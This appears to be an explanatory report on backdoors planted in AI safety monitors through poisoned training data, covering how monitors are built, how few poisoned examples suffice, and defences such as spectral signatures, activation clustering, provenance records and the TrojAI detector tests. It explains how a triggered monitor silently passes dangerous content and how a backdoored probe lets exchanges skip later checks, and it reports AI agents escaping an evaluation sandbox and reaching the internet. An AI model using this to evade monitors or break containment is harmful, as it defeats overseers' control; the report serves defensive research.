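# Training-time backdoors in AI safety monitors

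## What a safety monitor is and how a backdoor could get into it

A safety monitor is an AI model that checks the inputs, outputs or internal signals of another AI system and flags anything dangerous. Companies that offer large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, run monitors alongside them because there is too much traffic for staff to read, and because a model's training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. But a monitor is also trained, and anyone who can influence its training can influence its verdicts. One way is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model learns during training and shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a style or a topic. A monitor with a backdoor flags dangerous material correctly unless the material contains the trigger, in which case the monitor lets it pass.

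Most monitors now in use are classifiers, judges or probes. A classifier reads text and scores how harmful it is. Some classifiers read only the user's request and others only the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look innocent on their own. A judge is a general-purpose model that reads a longer record and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a "model-based reviewer" among the layers of the company's internal monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a press account of that system, reports that the reviewer examines an AI agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

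A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, rather than on text. The simplest version multiplies each of those numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Anthropic built a probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Probes need little extra computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

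Because probes take so little compute, developers often let a probe screen everything and use a larger model only on what looks suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, traces this arrangement back to a 2001 object-detection system, in which a layer that needed little compute rejected most of the negative cases.

### From base model to deployed monitor

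Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a good example of how a monitor is trained. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them mainly to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer makes a monitor by further training a general model, called the base model. For the version meant to be practical in daily use, the team started with Claude 3.5 Haiku before it was trained as an assistant.

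The next part is a written policy, the "constitution" of the name, which lists in ordinary English what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, it lists the purification of restricted chemicals as blocked and high-school chemistry as allowed. Sharma and colleagues found the list of allowed content essential because it keeps the finished classifier from refusing too much.

Language models then turn the policy into training data. The team had a model without the usual refusal training write requests across all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. Another prompted model removed cases where the first had still refused. The team multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the form of known attacks. For some versions, a model also invented new attacks. Outside contractors supplied a pool of harmless material. Labeling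 the generated examples takes little extra work because the model wrote each one to fit a category that the policy already defines as harmful or harmless.

Fine-tuning, which trains the base model further on a smaller dataset for one task, teaches the model to predict those labels. The input classifier judges a whole request at once. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can cut off an answer midway.

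The last step before deployment is to choose the threshold score above which the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while holding false positives (harmless items that the monitor flags) under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from a public collection of chats. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

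The 2026 successor costs less to run. A probe scores every exchange, and a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 runs only on those the probe escalates. The verdict on an escalated exchange depends on a weighted average of both scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

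For a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the team also tried replacing the original pipeline's yes-or-no labels with graded scores from another constitutional classifier, which meant training one monitor on another's output. The original labels worked about as well.

### A backdoor as a conditional rule

Write M(x) for the verdict that an untampered monitor gives on an input x. A monitor with a backdoor follows this rule:

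*If x contains the trigger, pass it. Otherwise, return M(x).*

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides a backdoor attack into injection and activation. Injection happens when the model trains on poisoned examples, which someone has altered or added to plant the backdoor. Activation happens later, when the attacker supplies the trigger to the finished model. The triggers in the survey range from single characters to sentence structure, meaning and style. The survey classes the last three as stealthier because text that carries them looks natural.

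Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

A monitor can have high clean accuracy even when its backdoor works every time. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 10,000 items without the trigger, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The monitor catches 950 of the dangerous items and wrongly flags 9 of the 9,000 harmless ones. This gives it a false negative rate (the share of dangerous items it passes) of 5%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a clean accuracy of 99.4%, which is decent by the usual standards. If someone who knows the trigger then adds it to 200 of the dangerous items the monitor caught, and the monitor passes all 200, the attack success rate is 100%.

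The developer's figures did not reveal this, because none of the 10,000 items contained the trigger. Even if five triggered items had ended up in the test by accident, the misses would have gone from 50 in 1,000 to 55 in 1,005, a rise of about half a percentage point. In a test of this size, chance alone can easily move the figure by more than that. To measure the attack success rate, a tester must already have the trigger or find it.

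Papers on jailbreaks also use "attack success rate", but with a different meaning. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards by exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks to 0.5% on one set of attacks. A monitor could do that well against jailbreaks and still have a backdoor that works every time.

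An attacker has to search for a jailbreak, and defenders can pay testers to search first. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system, and they found one high-risk vulnerability. This is good evidence about jailbreaks but much weaker evidence about backdoors. Testers usually develop a jailbreak by gradually improving a prompt that partly works, and they can't do that with a backdoor trigger that has no effect until it is complete.

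Jailbreaks also tend to make the model's answers worse, because they contort the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another. An attacker with a trigger may not need to contort the request, in which case the guarded model would answer with its usual accuracy.

### Who could tamper, and where

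Different people can tamper with different stages of the pipeline. The first stage is the base model, which is usually trained on a large amount of public text, so anyone who publishes on the web can influence it slightly. That may be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted one in models of up to 13 billion parameters using only 250 malicious documents. Targeting a monitor this way would be harder, because the planted behaviour would have to survive fine-tuning and then affect the verdicts of a classifier that did not exist when the attacker published the documents.

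A backdoor could also come from a supplier of data or models. Zhou and colleagues note that developers commonly download a public dataset or a ready-made model for fine-tuning, and they name both as routes for an attack. A backdoor in a ready-made model can persist in models built on it, so it could affect several monitors that share a base model. Anthropic fine-tunes its own models, so backdoors in ready-made models matter less there than for a small company that starts from an open model. But Anthropic does take harmless data from contractors, and anything a contractor labels harmless goes into training as an example of what to let through.

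An insider could reach every stage, but changes at some stages are much easier to see than at others. If someone deleted a topic from the constitution, any colleague who read the document could notice the gap. If someone raised the threshold, the monitor would miss more ordinary attacks, and the next test would show it. Neither change is a backdoor, since neither depends on a trigger. A few poisoned examples in a large dataset leave the policy intact and may not change the test results. A defender with limited time therefore has more reason to suspect the training data and the base model than the policy and the threshold.

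AI systems also help to build the dataset. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained the monitors in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* on about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information on biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models generated all of the prompts from a written constitution. In the 2025 pipeline, a model also decided which examples to discard as refusals, and in the 2026 work, a classifier supplied labels for a probe.

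If one of these helper models had a backdoor, or had for any reason learned to favour certain content, it could pass the fault on to the new monitor. This is a conjecture based on how the work is divided, not on an observed case. Research on attacks offers some support, since Zhou and colleagues describe methods that carry a backdoor from a "teacher" model into a "student" model that learns from it. When the helper model supplies labels, the new monitor could learn the backdoor only if its own training data included inputs with the trigger, which the faulty labeller would mark as harmless.

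### Why the failure is silent

An active backdoor in a monitor is harder to notice than a crash, because the monitor returns the verdict "harmless", as it does for nearly all traffic. In Anthropic's trial of the 2026 system, 99.95% of the traffic got that verdict. There is no error message or odd score to investigate, and the dangerous exchange appears in the logs as an ordinary conversation.

When monitors run in sequence, a backdoor in an early one can also keep later ones from flagging an exchange. In Anthropic's arrangement, the larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so a backdoor in the probe alone would be enough to get an exchange past both. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe a similar weakness to ordinary attacks, in which a prompt that the weak model misclassifies as safe never reaches the strong model.

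OpenAI has partly closed this gap. According to Diario TI, it sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample would also help against a backdoor. Each triggered exchange would have a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the reviewer model, and if the sampling is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty such exchanges reaches it would be about 64%. Catching the misbehaviour would then depend on the reviewer having no backdoor with the same trigger.

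A silent monitor could do more damage the more developers rely on it, and in 2026 they rely on monitors heavily. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. The company expanded the system considerably after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors for misaligned behaviour were switched off in that evaluation. When OpenAI replayed the recorded events with its current monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. No outside party has published a check of OpenAI's reconstruction.

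Monitors now inform decisions about training too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks the number of misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify the training. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. If a monitor had a backdoor, the flag count would stay low whenever the trigger was present, and people tracking the count could mistake that for good behaviour.

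In November 2026 OpenAI added Control Room, a central service that can cut off any research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that model output ends at most 35 seconds after the service receives an instruction to stop. If the service becomes unavailable, the system denies all requests for model output. But the instruction to stop a misbehaving job comes from a monitoring system that has detected a problem. If the monitor is running normally but fails to flag the misbehavior, Control Room receives no instruction and the job continues.

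## Poisoned training examples: how few are enough and how to find them

To plant a backdoor through the training data, an attacker has to get enough poisoned examples into the dataset without the developer finding them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. Earlier studies of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, had expressed the amount needed as a share of the data. This made large models look fairly safe, since even a tiny share of an enormous dataset is a lot of text to plant.

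### A near-constant number of documents

In the experiment with 250 malicious documents mentioned earlier, the team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the smallest read about 12 billion tokens and the largest about 260 billion. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, which made 72 models.

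The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was meant to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The team could measure this during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only once a model has learned to refuse. The team measured the rise in perplexity, which increases as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

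Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the text. For the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length, so the earlier assumption overstated the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of about 600.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further sets of experiments. In the first, they trained a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates whatever the share. In the second, they poisoned the fine-tuning data for an open Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increasing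 the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes tested.

The fine-tuning result matters more for monitors, because developers make monitors by fine-tuning on datasets far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

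Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and the study leaves open whether complicated ones need more examples. Its largest model is small by 2026 standards. The poisoned documents went straight into the training data, so the study does not show how many would get past a developer's filters. It also did not demonstrate a backdoor that survives realistic safety training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Fine-tuning poisoned models on examples that directly corrected the bad behaviour cut the attack success rate to nearly zero in the open model and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

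That last finding is mildly encouraging about a monitor made from a poisoned base model, since its fine-tuning data contains thousands of dangerous texts correctly labelled as dangerous. It is not reassuring if the poisoned examples are in the fine-tuning data itself. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, by Bowers, Ali and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, and that standard robustness tests might not reveal it.

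Bowers and colleagues suggest that AI companies restrict internal access to a classifier's fine-tuning dataset. They also list several checks that they did not test. A developer could have software review every training example, or require a person or a program to review each change to the dataset. A language model might also find the trigger by guessing repeatedly while the developer tracks how the classifier's scores change. The study measured robustness with fixed sets of attacks, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that human testers who adapt as they go might have noticed something those sets missed. The results therefore give reason to worry about testing with fixed sets of attacks, a common safeguard, but provide little evidence about the other safeguards.

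### What a test or a sample of the data can catch

If a tampered monitor and an untampered one agree on every input without the trigger, they get the same score on a test set with no triggers, as in the earlier example of 10,000 items. The score is then no evidence of tampering or its absence. By Bayes' rule, a developer who thought there was a 1% chance of tampering before the test should still think so after a perfect score.

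A larger test set helps only because it is more likely to contain the trigger by chance. If the trigger occurs in one in a billion ordinary texts, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1-in-100,000 chance of including it.

In practice, poisoning can disturb a model's other behaviour, but the change may be too small to notice. Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned models on eight standard benchmarks, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's on each, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. They also tested phrases that resemble the trigger. One fine-tuned model with a working backdoor behaved normally on 93% of these inputs, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would usually have seen nothing odd.

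The other obvious check is to read the training data. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 30,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and someone reads 1,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned example has a 1-in-30 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/30)^50 ≈ 82%.

This sounds good, but the reader also has to recognise the example as poisoned. Labels in a safety dataset are often debatable, and a reader who sees a borderline text marked harmless may put it down to an honest mistake. If the reader recognises only one poisoned example in five, each has a 1-in-150 chance of being both read and recognised, and the chance of catching any falls to

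1 − (1 − 1/150)^50 ≈ 28%.

To get back to 95%, the reader would have to go through about 8,700 examples, or 29% of the dataset.

Even the 28% holds only if the reader recognizes each poisoned example independently. Poisoned examples for one backdoor tend to resemble one another, so a given reader might recognize all of them or none. If one reader in five would recognize them all and the rest would recognize none, the chance is a fifth of 82%, or about 16%. Repetition could also raise the chance, since a reader who sees the same peculiarity three times may start to wonder about it.

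Because an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is, random sampling is less likely to catch one as the dataset grows. If the developer doubles the dataset to 60,000 examples and the attacker still needs only 50, the chance that someone reading a sample of 1,000 will find one drops from 28% to about 15%. Sampling is very unlikely to work for pretraining data. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 1,000 would include one of the 250 poisoned documents about once in 600 attempts.

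### Spectral signatures

A developer can do better than random reading by working out which examples look suspicious to begin with. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to do this from a model's activations. A network trained on poisoned data learns that the trigger is a strong clue to the label, so its activations come to represent the trigger prominently. The learning that makes the backdoor work also pushes the poisoned examples away from the clean ones. The method has these steps:

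1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poisoned examples included.
2. Take all the examples with one label. For each example x_i, record the activations at a late layer as a vector R(x_i).
3. Compute the average of these vectors, R̄, and subtract it from each one. This centres the activations on zero.
4. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and find its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction in which the activations are most spread out.
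5. Give each example the score ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)², which is the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the developer thinks the data could contain.
7. Repeat for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Most examples with a given label are clean, so the average is close to them, and the poisoned examples lie far from it on one side. The distance is squared, so it doesn't matter which side they are on.

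The method depends on v pointing from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label's examples and d the distance between the average clean activation and the average poisoned one. Poisoning then adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If that is large compared with the natural variance, the line becomes the direction of greatest spread and v lies close to it. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups whenever

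d² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper bound on the natural variance within each group in any direction.

Because ε is in the denominator, the guarantee requires a larger distance when a smaller fraction of a label's examples is poisoned. When 5% are poisoned, it needs a distance of about 11σ. If half of the dataset in the review example is labelled harmless and all 50 poisoned examples are in that half, ε is one in 300 and the guarantee needs about 42σ. If the dataset grows fourfold and the attacker still plants 50, the required distance doubles. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper's constants were not optimised, so the method may work at shorter distances. But it still gets harder when the dataset grows and the number of poisoned examples does not, which is the situation Souly and colleagues describe.

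The original experiments used much larger shares. Tran and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, and added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of one label's images. In most runs, a single round of removal left few or no poisoned images. In the worst run in their main results, 57 of 250 remained. The retrained network in that run misclassified 2% of images with the trigger, compared with 74% before the removal and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

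The drawback is that the method discards a lot of clean data. A developer who allows for 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of ten labels, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

A monitor poses a difficulty that CIFAR-10 does not, because the natural variance within its "harmless" label is likely to be large. A monitor usually has only two labels, and "harmless" covers everything from poetry to school chemistry. In a mild test of this problem, with cats and dogs merged into a single label, the method still removed all the poisoned images from that label. But cats and dogs are much more alike than the examples a monitor labels harmless.

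### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) start from the same idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They also train on the untrusted data and sort the activations by label, but then they compress each example's activations to ten numbers and use k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the examples into two clusters. Spectral signatures rank every example and leave the developer to decide how many to remove, whereas activation clustering picks out a particular group and leaves the developer to decide whether it is poisoned.

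K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to do this. The one that needed the least computation was comparing cluster sizes, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half (70 to 30 at worst) while poisoned ones split into a large cluster and a small one. The most reliable was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the examples left out. The new network mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, but gives most poisoned examples the label of the class they belonged to before the attacker altered them. Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples that kept their label by the number that went to the most common other label. This ratio was never above 0.13 for poisoned clusters and never below 3.5 for clean ones.

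The method found almost every poisoned example among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. The film reviews are the most similar of these to a monitor's data. Their smaller cluster held 479 reviews and the larger one 4,798. When software listed the main topics of each cluster, the trigger was at the top of the smaller cluster's list, so a person reading it would not have needed to know what to look for.

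In these tests, however, between 10% and 33% of a class was poisoned. Since k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, it would probably not isolate 50 examples out of 15,000. Clean and poisoned activations also separate poorly when the trigger is as slight as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, according to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

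### Backdoors and ordinary features

Both methods treat poisoned examples as outliers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) object that nothing in the data distinguishes a backdoor from any other feature a model learns. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. By the usual definition this is a backdoor, yet each poisoned image, a cat in a hat labelled "cat", is a sensible training example.

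They also found backdoors that nobody had planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to another picture makes a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". A detector that reports every small feature with a strong effect on the verdict would report this too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives some support from the opposite case, in which a detector misses such backdoors. The paper applied activation clustering to images carrying backdoors found in normally trained models. The scores did not separate those images from clean ones, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with backdoors.

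Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the model's activations, and an attacker who knows this can try to prevent that separation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. Some divide the data among several models to guarantee a result, but they also have to assume something about how many clean examples contain each useful feature.

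The objection is right about detection, but it is a weaker argument against screening a monitor in practice. Suppose that almost every exam question in a monitor's training data was harmless, and the monitor learned to pass anything laid out like one. Nobody tampered with the monitor, but the developer would still want to fix the fault. A screening method that cannot distinguish this fault from sabotage can help the developer repair the monitor, but it cannot show whether an insider was responsible. The main drawback is false alarms, because a method that looks for strong features will also flag the ones that the monitor properly relies on.

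Their own method makes an assumption tied to what the attacker wants: that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength by counting. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature, when k of the training examples have that feature and the example being judged is not among them. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the difference made by one more training example. A successful attack needs g to climb from a low value to a high one as the attacker adds poisoned examples, so s must be large somewhere along the way. This fits well with the finding about small numbers. If a few dozen examples are enough to plant a backdoor, each of them has a large effect.

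Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and used the results to estimate how much the presence of each training example changes the model's output on every other example. They then searched for the group of examples that most strongly support one another. An exact search is impractical, so they ran an approximate one many times and scored each example by how often it ended up in the chosen group. Finally, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one experiment) and trained a new network on the rest.

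The table gives the new network's percentage accuracy on images containing the trigger, for four of the eight attacks. Higher accuracy is better for the defender. Without screening, accuracy on ordinary images was about 87%.

| Attack | No screening | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 85.1 |
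| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 83.7 |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% poisoned | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 84.7 |

Activation clustering did almost nothing against the wrong-label attacks, and spectral signatures did little. The spectral result is hard to reconcile with the good results Tran and colleagues got on the same image collection. The reason for the gap is unclear because the two papers used different networks and different amounts of poisoned data, and Khaddaj's team wrote their own version of the spectral algorithm. The gap suggests that a method's success against one set of attacks is weak evidence that it will work against another.

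The newer method also has weaknesses. An existing defence that looks at how examples affect accuracy did slightly better in six of the eight experiments, though much worse in one of the other two. In one experiment with many poisoned images, the newer method's key assumption failed. Half the dataset already contained more than enough of them to plant the backdoor, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller subsets fixed this, but the problem was diagnosed by looking at images known to be poisoned, and a real defender would not have that information. Fine-tuning a language model 100,000 times to check one dataset is also impractical, so using the method for a monitor would require a way to estimate each example's effect with far less computation.

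### Screening the data of language models

Spectral signatures and activation clustering suit monitors better than chatbots in one respect, because both methods compare examples that share a label. A monitor's fine-tuning data has labels, unlike pretraining text. A set of 30,000 examples is smaller than CIFAR-10, and recording the activations for all of it would take very little compute compared with training the monitor.

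There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well spectral signatures work for language data, and some of it comes from models of computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on such models succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned, and that a developer comparing models could be led to prefer the poisoned one. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which spectral signatures had a high detection rate in simple code models, both for fixed triggers and for triggers made of sentence or code structure. It also describes an adaptation for code that scores examples along several singular vectors instead of only the first. This should help when the direction of greatest spread comes from natural variation in the data.

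Even 1% is about six times the poisoned share in the review example. Souly and colleagues call for defences that still work when the number of poisoned examples stays constant. Neither they nor Bowers and colleagues tried spectral signatures or activation clustering on their own poisoned datasets, so there is no good estimate of how well either method would find a few dozen poisoned examples in a modern monitor's training data.

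A method that scores training examples for signs of poisoning might not have to be very accurate if the developer reads the highest-scoring examples instead of deleting them. Suppose the ranking is poor and puts only 5 of the 50 poisoned examples among the top 150. A reader who recognises one in five poisoned examples has about a 67% chance of catching at least one of those five. The same reader would have about a 5% chance if the 150 examples were chosen at random. Once the developer has confirmed one poisoned example, they can search the rest of the data for similar ones.

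Having a separate model check every label would also change the odds of detection. Even if it recognised only one in fifty poisoned examples on average, it would have a 64% chance of catching at least one, because it would read all of them. This estimate again assumes that each recognition is independent. Bowers and colleagues did not test this kind of exhaustive review. A checking model from the same compromised source as the training data might miss every poisoned example.

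### Records of origin and control of access

Besides screening a dataset for poisoned examples, a developer can make it harder for anyone to add them unnoticed. The main official guidance is *AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the guidance came out on 22 May 2025 and makes ten recommendations, mainly for government agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure. The data supply chain is one of the three main areas of risk it covers.

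Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, a British notice about the guidance, lists the recommended actions. The first is to use reliable sources and keep a cryptographically signed database of where data came from. The next is to verify data in storage and in transit with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one label changes the code. The guidance also recommends digital signatures on revisions, which let anyone confirm that the holder of a particular key approved a particular version.

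Hashes and signatures would reveal whether someone had altered the dataset after its approval. They would not detect examples that were already poisoned when an authorised person signed the file, and a contractor or an insider with legitimate access could supply such examples.

Records of origin are more useful here, because a reviewer can use them to decide where to look. Suppose one contractor supplied 1,000 of the 30,000 examples, including all 50 poisoned ones. If a reviewer reads 100 examples from each supplier and recognises one in five of the poisoned examples they read, the chance of catching this contractor is about 64%. If the reviewer instead reads 100 examples chosen at random from the whole dataset, the chance is about 3%. Once the reviewer has found a poisoned example, they can also use the records to check which other datasets the same contractor contributed to.

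Two-person review is aimed at insiders. A change to the dataset takes effect only after a second person approves it, so an insider needs an accomplice or has to get the poisoned examples past a colleague. A colleague reviewing only 50 new examples will probably read them all, but might miss the same 50 in a delivery of 10,000 because they would check only a sample. Review should therefore work better if developers keep changes small. No published test has measured how often a second reviewer catches poisoned examples in a monitor's data. Bowers and colleagues name this kind of review as a plausible protection but leave it to future work.

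Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, proposes tamper-proof records of all the data used to train a model. The company could then filter the data before training, or keep it and use it to guide audits of the finished model. The note also suggests restricting knowledge of how the filter works, since an attacker who can repeatedly test examples against it may find some that get through. However, fewer colleagues can then check the filter for mistakes.

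Forethought pairs these records with another security measure, which is to prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model for a different one. The author suspects that leading AI companies cannot yet do this reliably. If so, an insider could leave the signed dataset untouched, train a second monitor on a poisoned copy, and deploy it in place of the first.

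## The TrojAI programme: testing backdoor detectors

A developer who buys a finished monitor, or suspects that someone has swapped a deployed one, cannot rely on screening the training data, which may be missing or may not be what the model learned from. The developer can instead look for a backdoor in the model itself. In February 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop and test detectors that do this. The name comes from "Trojan", another word for a backdoor.

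According to IARPA's web page, *TrojAI*, the programme aims to develop software that can detect backdoors quickly and accurately before anyone deploys the model. Work started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to include removing backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026.

One of its examples is a backdoored monitor, although this monitor guards a computer network instead of an AI system. Someone poisons the training data of an AI intrusion detector, which watches traffic for signs of an attack. The detector then passes any traffic that carries the trigger.

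### How the tests worked

IARPA paid several research teams to build detectors, and the US standards institute NIST ran the tests with three other laboratories. Each round covered one task, such as classifying images or judging whether a text is positive or negative. The testers trained a set of models for the task and planted backdoors in about half of them. They made 19,264 models in total, from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

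The testers published some of the models, with labels showing which had backdoors, so that the teams could develop their methods, and kept the rest hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on the hidden models using a machine with no internet access. The detector received a model, but not its training data, and returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. The scores went on a public leaderboard, which outside teams could also enter.

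Teams could submit about every twelve hours, so they could gradually tune a detector to the hidden models without seeing them. To check for this, the testers held back another set of models that did not count towards the leaderboard.

The main measure was eventually AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC somewhat overstates how useful a detector would be to a developer with a single monitor, who has nothing to rank it against and needs a score threshold for rejecting it. A detector can rank models well even if nobody knows where to set that threshold.

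### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines only a model's parameters, or weights, without running it. It relies on reference models already known to be clean or backdoored. For each one, the defender computes statistics of the weights in every layer, such as the mean, the spread, the extremes and the singular values (which describe the structure of a matrix of weights). The defender then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

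One team in the programme skipped the statistics and used the weights themselves. If T is the list of all the weights in a model, their detector computes

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b)),

where the vector w and the number b come from training on the reference models. This is the same kind of formula as a simple probe, applied to weights instead of activations. To keep the number of inputs manageable, the team kept only the 1,000 weights that best separated clean models from backdoored ones.

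A network's hidden units can be listed in any order without changing what the network computes, so the 500th weight in one model may have nothing to do with the 500th in another. Sorting the weights by size within each layer helped when the models had started from different random values. On one set of small image classifiers, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. When the models had all started from the same pre-trained network, their weights were already in matching order, so sorting discarded information and, in one case, lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

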